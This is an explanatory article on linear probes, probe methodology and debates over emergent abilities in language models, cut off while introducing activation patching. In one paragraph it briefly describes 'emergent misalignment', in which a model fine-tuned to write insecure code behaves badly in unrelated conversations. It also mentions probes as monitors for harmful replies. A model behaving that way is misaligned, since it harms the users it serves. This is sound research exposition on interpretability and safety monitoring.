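# Linear probes and linear approximations for understanding emergent behaviour in large language models

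## What are activations, linear representations and emergent capabilities?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Linear probes and linear approximations are tools for studying its internal computation. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some property, such as whether a film review is favourable, from numbers computed inside the model. A linear approximation is a linear map that replaces part of the network's computation. Both tools take little computing power, and their results are fairly easy to inspect, because a linear function is only a weighted sum. Researchers also apply them to abilities and behaviours that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, during training, or after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Whether a weighted sum can capture such changes depends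 on how models store information and on whether the changes are as sudden as they look.

### From tokens to activations

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). An embedding table assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that every transformer layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of one layer as two additions. If h is the residual stream before the layer, then

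h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ passes on to the next layer. The survey leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that is close to linear for any fixed input.

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between token positions. An attention head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each position. For each position, the head then takes the dot product of the query with the key at that position and at every earlier one, which gives a set of scores. A softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to sum the values, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, and adds it to the residual stream. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that processes positions separately. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each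 resulting number (the original transformer set negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, an output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 640 residual-stream activations, one for each position after each layer. Each layer adds its outputs to the residual stream, so each of these vectors equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of every attention and MLP block through that layer.

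### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that the activations encode. A direction is a vector in activation space, and projecting an activation onto it gives one number. A model represents sentiment as a direction if this number is high for favourable reviews, low for hostile ones and in between for lukewarm ones. Many researchers also expect that adding a multiple of the direction to the activations during a run, which they call steering, will make the model's output more favourable.

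The idea is older than transformers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its prominence to work from 2013 on word vectors, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman". The pattern was inconsistent even then. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this kind but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

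The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode features as directions. Elhage and colleagues popularized it in 2022, and Smith pointed out in 2024 that it can be read in a strong or a weak form. In the strong form, all features are directions, so an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, count against this form. The weak form holds that some features are directions, which is much harder to refute because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict it. For this reason, Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. They also want authors to distinguish the claim that a feature is linearly decodable (a linear probe can predict it on new data) from the claim that the model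 uses it.

Whether a probe finds a linear representation can depend on how researchers define the feature. In a 2023 study described in the survey, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small GPT-style model of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" or "yours", from the standpoint of the player to move.

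The architecture gives reasons to expect models to represent features as directions. Attention heads and MLP blocks both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, which projects the activation onto the direction given by each row. Any later component can therefore read a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, while a feature with a more complicated shape may need nonlinear processing first. The output layer similarly scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's vector.

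Jiang and colleagues (2024) extended the point about the output layer, arguing theoretically that softmax and the usual training loss together promote linear structure. But Lee and colleagues note that such results cover only the last activation before the output matrix. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation for this. The argument from architecture therefore makes linearity plausible in the layers that researchers probe most, but does not establish it.

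### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly represents far more than a few thousand features. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model encodes more features than the space has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This is possible because a high-dimensional space can hold a great many directions that are nearly perpendicular.

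Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with each other. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions of length one, each multiplied by a strength. Its projection onto the direction for feature j equals the strength of j plus, for every other active feature, that feature's strength times the dot product of the two directions. These extra terms are zero when the directions are perpendicular. When the directions are nearly perpendicular, each term is small, and the total stays small as long as few features are active at once. A probe that reads a single direction will pick up some of this interference from unrelated features.

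Superposition would explain why individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. It would also explain why sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary, can extract millions of features from a space with far fewer dimensions. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis for large language models. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such mixed neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

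### Three uses of "emergent"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent capability, which is an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have. Performance stays near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above that level, and extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the rise. The paper's examples include three-digit addition and subtraction. OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and above-chance results came only with PaLM, a Google model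 with 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues did not treat these thresholds as fixed. In one study, fine-tuning on written instructions hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, but another group soon obtained the same instruction-following ability in smaller models with a different architecture. Better data can also lower the threshold. Such a threshold depends on the model family and how it was trained, so we can infer rather little from it about the ability itself.

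Researchers also call abilities emergent when they appear abruptly during the training of a single model. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. After the sequence A B C A B, it raises the probability of C. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form within a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the models they studied. The models' ability to use a long context improved sharply in the same window, while the overall training loss showed only a small bump.

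A third use of "emergent" concerns fine-tuning. In "emergent misalignment", developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and the model then behaves badly in conversations unrelated to code. The misalignment is called emergent because the change is unexpectedly broad, and the finding doesn't involve comparing models of different sizes. Since the three uses of the word differ, evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others. From here on, "emergent capability" on its own has the sense related to model size.

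### The objection from measurement

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

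| Accuracy per token | Exact matches on a ten-token answer | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.90 | about 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | about 90% | 0.1 |

A model family whose accuracy per token climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.99 will seem to have no ability at first and then to acquire it. A small test makes this worse. A small model that gets 0.1% exact matches has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

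Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden, because they give full credit when the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives a simple model of this effect. An underlying score rises with the logarithm of scale, but the benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a threshold, so the reported ability jumps from 0 to 1 without any abrupt change in the score.

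Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to give the right answer, performance improved smoothly. On larger test sets, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had annotated by hand appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities that a model assigns to the options.

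This is strong evidence that many published curves exaggerate how abrupt the change was. The exact-match curve still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for one with a single wrong digit.

### Replies to the objection

Wei and colleagues had already raised part of this objection in the original paper. They warned that exact matching can hide gradual progress, and found on six BIG-Bench tasks that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores were still near random. They considered exact matching at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer with every token correct.

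Du and colleagues (2024) later tested continuous metrics on other benchmarks in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They evaluated intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, another exam. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve sharply once the pre-training loss fell below a certain value. Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by that loss rather than by model size.

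*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) offers an explanation for the flat part of the curve. Wu and Lo ran 56 models on MMLU, sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty, and scored the answers with a variant of the Brier score. On hard questions, performance first got worse with scale and then improved, in a U shape. On easy questions, it improved, declined and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancel at first, and average performance starts to rise sharply at about the scale where results on easy questions begin to improve for the second time.

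One hard question asks where heat does not flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to an option that would be correct if the question didn't contain "not", and 0.18 to the correct option, so they did worse than a model with no language ability would. The early part of these curves calls for some caution because Wu and Lo define difficulty by the scores of the models below the threshold, which creates some of the initial spread between groups.

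Their results also suggest that the answer varies by task. Under the continuous score, a Persian question-answering task improved smoothly, while MMLU and arithmetic still showed a sharp rise. The arithmetic result does not necessarily contradict that of Schaeffer and colleagues, because they had models write out the digits, whereas Wu and Lo used multiple-choice questions.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) question the assumption, which both camps tend to share, that one training run per model size is enough. A run depends on a random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. The team trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs solving the longer problems and others failing.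 As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually. A researcher who trains only one model at each size may see a sudden jump if one run fails and the run at the next size succeeds, or may happen to see a smooth line.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so they did not come from a threshold in the metric. Success also required a minimum capacity. Successful runs first appeared, quite abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer. But most runs did not succeed until the models were larger, so a curve from single runs would put this minimum too high.

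Training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so the evidence from real language models is less direct. The team took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its final attention layer and output layer 80 times, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, one cluster of runs stayed near zero accuracy and the other reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all runs were around or above that level. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B showed no such split at 10%. The models in the low cluster had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the experiment shows two clusters for a fairly simple skill, but does not show that reasoning in frontier models emerges in the same way.

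More recent work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary statistics, in small models. This is evidence about training, not model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger when it survives changes of metric, question subset and prompt, and when an identified mechanism supports it. In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes inside the model. Tung-Yu Wu and Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the survey, also co-wrote replies to the objection, but the conclusion fits the evidence from both sides.

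### What activations could add

Researchers cannot answer that question from scores alone, because a gradual internal change and an abrupt one can produce the same curve. In "grokking", a phenomenon seen mostly in small models trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, accuracy on new problems stays near chance for a long time and then rises steeply. Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism behind the correct answers grew gradually throughout the plateau. A more sudden internal change can also precede the rise in accuracy. Chen and colleagues studied a model that learns to fill in missing words. During a sharp drop in its loss, the model developed attention patterns that follow grammatical structure, and its accuracy on a grammar test improved only afterwards.

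Researchers who measure activations across model sizes or checkpoints can therefore ask whether information relevant to a task was already present while scores were flat. If it was, the jump in scores may come from the scoring method, or from a late step that uses the information. If the information appears at the same time as the jump, a change in the model itself becomes more likely.

Probe accuracy is usually a thresholded score too, so a feature that strengthens smoothly along a direction can seem to appear suddenly. A linear probe may also miss information that a model stores in a curved form. If the model later rearranges that information along a direction, the probe's accuracy will jump even though the model had the information all along.

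## How is a linear probe trained, and what does its accuracy show?

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as a general tool for studying neural networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, probe error fell at nearly every layer, from 99% at the input to 31% just before the output. This steady improvement surprised them because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the categories linearly separable.

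### From labelled examples to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the sentiment of film reviews. The researcher collects reviews, labels each one favourable or hostile, runs them through the model, and saves one activation per review from a chosen layer and token position. The last token is a common choice because attention lets it draw on all the earlier tokens. Other probes score every token and combine the scores. Researchers often train a separate probe at each layer and compare the results. The model's weights stay frozen while the probe trains, so training the probe cannot add information to the model.

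The researcher fits the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. This is essential because activations have so many dimensions. With 5,120 dimensions, for example, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training examples means very little. Choosing the layer also requires separate data, because a researcher who tries 40 layers and reports the best test score will slightly overstate the probe's accuracy.

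The most common linear probe is logistic regression. For an activation h, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the predicted probability that the review is favourable, w is a vector of weights, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which sums −log p over the favourable reviews and −log(1 − p) over the hostile ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. This loss has no suboptimal local minima. For more than two classes, softmax replaces σ.

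A simpler method takes the difference of class means. If μ₁ is the average activation of the favourable reviews and μ₀ that of the hostile ones, then

w = μ₁ − μ₀ and b = −w · (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

The boundary then lies halfway between the two averages, and the method requires no optimisation.

The two methods can give different directions. For example, in an invented set of six reviews with two-dimensional activations, the favourable reviews average (6, 2) and the hostile ones average (3, 2), so the difference of means is (3, 0) and b is −13.5. A score above zero counts as favourable.

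| Review | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Difference of means: 3h₁ − 13.5 | Logistic regression: h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | (4, 1) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Favourable | (6, 2) | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Favourable | (8, 3) | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Hostile | (1, 1) | −10.5 | −1.5 |
| Hostile | (3, 2) | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Hostile | (5, 3) | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The difference of means gets two of the six reviews wrong. Logistic regression gets all six right because it also uses h₂. On its own, h₂ carries no information about sentiment, since it takes the same values in both classes. But within each class it rises with h₁ (it might track the length of the review), so subtracting 2h₂ cancels that variation. With the weights in the table, the probe gives each favourable review a probability of 0.82 and each hostile one 0.18. Scaling up the weights and the constant would keep lowering the loss, which is one reason for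 the penalty.

Accuracy depends on where the boundary lies, so many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The six reviews form nine pairs of a favourable and a hostile review. The difference of means ranks eight correctly, all except (4, 1) against (5, 3), so its AUROC is 0.89 although its accuracy is 67%. AUROC does not depend on how common the positives are, so a probe that monitors conversations for a rare behaviour can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms.

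### Baselines and control tasks

In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether an accuracy of 87.8 is high or low. Judging that requires a baseline, so researchers compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, or of a probe on simpler inputs such as static word vectors. They also probe networks with random weights, and these probes are often surprisingly accurate. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through an untrained network cut probe error from 8% to 2%. Random transformations can make classes easier to separate, so a probe's accuracy on a trained model may be partly due to the architecture and the input.

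Some of the accuracy can also come from the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this, called selectivity. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

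| Probe and activations | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On the first layer, the neural network beats the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on real tags and by more than 20 on random ones, so its slightly higher score on real tags may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's second layer are hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained layer with random weights. But a probe on the untrained layer memorises random tags more easily, which suggests that this probe relies more on recognising individual words. Linear probes also memorise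 a good deal, as their 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise control tasks because the best possible solution to one is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memory is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst probe in the study, but the other experiments suggested the opposite. Activations can help a probe learn random labels if they make each word easy to identify, which control tasks assume cannot happen. Low selectivity therefore does not necessarily mean that the probe is too powerful.

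The original control tasks suit properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they are concerned about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a written chain of reasoning, once copied into another run, will lead the model to the correct answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments scored above this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their scores.

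### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a way to measure that effort. In its setup, Alice has activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is one bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.015 bits for a probability of 0.99. But Bob doesn't have the probe yet, so the total must also include the bits needed to get the probe to him.

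In the online version of the code, Alice and Bob train identical probes as the labels arrive. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe. They both train on those labels, and she uses the resulting probe to encode the next block, up to 0.2% of the data. They retrain and continue with larger blocks until Bob has everything. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the length of the code is

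L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples makes expensive predictions early on, so the code is short only if the activations reveal the labels after a few examples. A second version, the variational code, charges directly for the information in the probe's weights. The two versions gave similar results.

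Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a neural-network probe. On the word vectors below the first layer, the probe scored 96.3% on random tags and 93.7% on real ones, which would suggest that the vectors encode random labels better than grammar. The online code lengths were more sensible, at 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, but their code was never shorter. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. For part of speech on another dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for a randomly initialised one, but the untrained model's code was about 50% longer. Code length still depends on the probe family and the dataset, as Belinkov notes, so code lengths are comparable only when these stay the same.

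### Does a probe measure information?

People often describe a successful probe as evidence that a model "contains information" about a property. Pimentel and colleagues took this description literally and reached an awkward conclusion. In information theory, the information that a representation R carries about a property T is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between a property T and a representation R is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe can only underestimate mutual information, and a better probe gives a closer estimate. Researchers who want to estimate it should therefore use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex, and the worry that the probe has "learned the task" makes no sense for this purpose.

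A short proof shows that the activations of BERT, a 2018 transformer from Google, contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, so the activations contain at most as much as the sentence. Two different sentences will almost certainly produce different activations, because the activations are vectors of real numbers and an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely. The sentence could therefore in principle be reconstructed from the activations, which means that they contain at least as much information as the sentence. The proof does not depend on BERT having learned anything, so it applies equally to an untrained network or to a model that fails at the task.

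Pimentel and colleagues also estimated mutual information in eleven languages, using deep neural networks as probes. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. BERT's activations gave higher estimates for part of speech in only five of the languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT added at most 12%. Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is theoretically impossible with a perfect probe. These probes had a limited number of examples and could not extract all the available information.

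The usual reply is that probing should measure how easy the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio had already made this point by comparing a picture of a lion with the same image file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognise the lion only from the picture. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) likewise distinguishes probes from ordinary classifiers by their aim of measuring ease of decoding. Pimentel and colleagues accept this goal as meaningful and urge researchers to define it rigorously. Description length is one possible definition. Restricting the probe to a linear function is a cruder one, but it suits transformers fairly well because their attention heads and MLP blocks also begin with a linear map.

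If a linear probe fails on small models and succeeds on larger ones that read the same text, scale has made the information easier to extract.

### Present, decodable and used

Lee and colleagues ask authors to distinguish features that are linearly decodable from features that the model uses. A weaker claim is that the information is present, meaning that some function, however complicated, could recover it. The proof about BERT makes this claim almost trivial. A probe with good controls can establish that a property is linearly decodable, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the information and find that the output changes as expected for that property.

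Models carry information that their task doesn't require. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on datasets where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

To test for use, researchers have to intervene. Ablation removes the component of an activation along a direction v of length one:

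h′ = h − (h · v)v

The model then continues its computation from h′. If it relied on that direction, its performance on tasks that need the property should fall. Steering instead sets h′ = h + αv. If the model uses the direction, positive and negative values of α should shift its output in opposite ways.

The best direction for a classifier is not always the best one to ablate. In the earlier example, logistic regression separated the reviews perfectly along (1, −2). If we ablate that direction, all six activations fall on a single line, but a new probe along that line still ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly. The difference of means was a worse classifier, but ablating its direction sets h₁ to zero and leaves both classes with the same three activations, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart. If an ablation leaves most of the information about a property in place, a model may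 therefore seem not to use the property even when it does.

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews several experiments that test whether models use the grammatical features a probe can detect. Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic features such as part of speech from a model's activations and measured how much its performance on its main task fell. Removing a feature that a probe could predict accurately did not always have a large effect. There is better evidence that models use the grammatical number of nouns (singular or plural). Lasri and colleagues erased number from BERT's activations and found that the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. When a recurrent network got agreement wrong, Giulianelli and colleagues shifted its activations so that a probe's prediction moved slightly towards the right number, and the network's accuracy improved.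 These two results complement each other because erasing a feature might simply disrupt the model, whereas a random disturbance would be unlikely to correct its mistakes.

Interventions also need controls, because any large change to an activation can damage the output. Researchers should compare the effect of the chosen direction with the effects of random directions of the same length. A negative result is hard to interpret, since the model may contain a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the added vector may be too weak or too strong.

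### A probe that could not distinguish reasoning from format

Perfect accuracy can come from a badly designed dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, has separate internal representations of three kinds of reasoning. Following common practice, they took each kind from a different benchmark:

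- 250 questions from LogiQA 2.0, for deduction (applying rules to reach a necessary conclusion)
- 250 science questions from ARC-Challenge, for induction (generalising from observed patterns)
- 250 questions from αNLI, for abduction (choosing the hypothesis that best explains two observations)

They used the same prompt template for all 750 questions, switched off the model's separate thinking mode, and saved the activation at the last input token in every layer. They trained logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32. A test that shuffled the labels 5,000 times ruled out chance as an explanation for the result (p < 0.0002). The three groups also formed clearly separate clusters.

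But every deductive question came from LogiQA, and every inductive one from ARC. A probe for the name of the benchmark uses exactly the same labels as a probe for the type of reasoning, and it also scored 100%. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, topic and layout, and αNLI offers two options where the others offer four. The number of options isn't the whole explanation, because the probe stayed almost perfect on the 500 questions with four options. (Sahoo and colleagues report that the number of options alone predicts the type of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy. This looks too low, since a classifier could label every two-option question abductive and every four-option question deductive, and be right 66.7% of the time.)

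The team then used a linear regression to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

This step cannot support such a strong conclusion, because accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen3-14B did represent deduction. Benchmark and reasoning type are the same variable in this dataset, so subtracting everything the benchmark predicts also removes the average difference between reasoning types, whatever its cause. That leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to use, as with the reviews after we ablated the difference of means. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal, and suggest repeating it without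 the benchmark variable.

Their other two tests are also limited. In one, they compared the model's written answers with short descriptions of each type of reasoning. The closest description was of the intended type for 42.5% of answers, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks, although similarity to a handwritten description is a rough measure of how a model reasons. In the other test, they took questions the model had answered wrongly and steered it at layer 32 with the difference of means between two reasoning types. It then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one (p = 0.286), but the test covered at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

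The study does show that 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate reasoning modes, because differences between the benchmarks were enough to produce it. It is still unknown whether the model has such modes. Finding out would require deductive, inductive and abductive questions with the same layout and similar vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues recommend that, until such datasets exist, researchers who combine benchmarks always report how well a probe predicts which benchmark each example came from.

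### Training data and transfer

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) avoids most of this confound by pairing examples. Checkervarty trained probes to detect three things in conversations: a high-stakes situation, a reply that could harm someone, and a reply that follows the user's instruction. Each of the six test sets for instruction-following pairs each user message with one reply that complies and one that does not, so a probe that reacts only to the topic scores no better than chance. Most of the tests for harmful replies use the same design.

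The study trained probes on activations from layer 32 of Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT, using conversations written by four language models. It varied the size of the training set from 10 to 590 conversations and evaluated the probes on 14 test sets. Probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies made half of their eventual improvement with a median of 22 training examples, while probes for instruction-following needed 164.

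The obvious explanation is that instruction-following is harder to detect, but the study found little support for it. When the training examples were of the same kind as the test examples, about 11 were enough to reach the halfway point for instruction-following, compared with 7 for the other two concepts. The larger difference was in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the others:

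| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, generated conversations | AUROC on other kinds, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

An AUROC of 0.59 is not far above guessing. A probe that learns to spot unjustified refusals, for example, may be of little use for spotting replies that contradict a document the user supplied, although both fail to follow instructions. Checkervarty offers a rough formula for the extra data that a mixed training set requires. If a concept covers K kinds of conversation and the transfer AUROC is T, the number of examples grows by a factor of

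R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For instruction-following in real conversations, with K = 6 and T = 0.59, the formula gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 test sets of real data and 8 of the 13 test sets of generated data. The study covers only three concepts and one type of probe. The order of the concepts was the same on three smaller models.

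The training examples can also make a decodable property look absent. Instruction-following probes reached an average AUROC of 0.71 with 590 examples when the prompt for generating conversations described only the concept, not the kinds of conversation in the tests. Probes of the same type reached 0.98 when trained on data from the test distributions. The activations were the same in both cases, so the low score came from the training data.

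## How can a network's computation be approximated by a linear map?

A linear approximation replaces part of the network's computation after an activation with a linear map, to describe what the network does with that activation, whereas a linear probe only reads a property from it. The map can be exact at a single input or an average over many inputs. Its accuracy on other inputs depends on how much the network's response to small changes varies between inputs.

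### Slopes and large steps

Any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. The first-order Taylor expansion uses this fact to predict a function's value near a point x₀ from its value and slope there:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀)

In a network, the input and output are vectors, and the Jacobian J takes the place of the slope. This is the matrix of first derivatives of the later activations with respect to the earlier ones. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. The expansion around an activation h₀ is

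f(h) ≈ f(h₀) + J(h − h₀)

The right-hand side is a matrix times h plus a constant. Mathematicians call this an affine map, but papers on language models usually call it linear.

The sigmoid σ from logistic regression shows how the expansion can fail. At an input of 6, σ is 0.9975 and its slope is only 0.0025, so the curve is nearly flat ("saturated"). The table compares the actual fall in σ as the input decreases from 6 with the fall predicted from this slope.

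| New input | Actual fall in σ | Fall predicted from the slope at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 0.00026 | 0.00025 |
| 5 | 0.0042 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0074 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.015 |

The prediction is good for a step of 0.1 but too small by a factor of more than 30 for a step of 6. Expanding around 0 instead makes the predicted change too large. The slope there is 0.25, so the predicted value of σ rises from 0.5 to 2.0 when the input goes from 0 to 6, although σ can never exceed 1.

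### Estimating interventions from gradients

Large steps matter because researchers often want to know the effect of replacing an activation entirely. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. For example, the first prompt might ask which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and the second might ask the same about the Colosseum. If copying an activation from the second run into the first makes "Rome" more likely, the model probably uses that activation to find the city.

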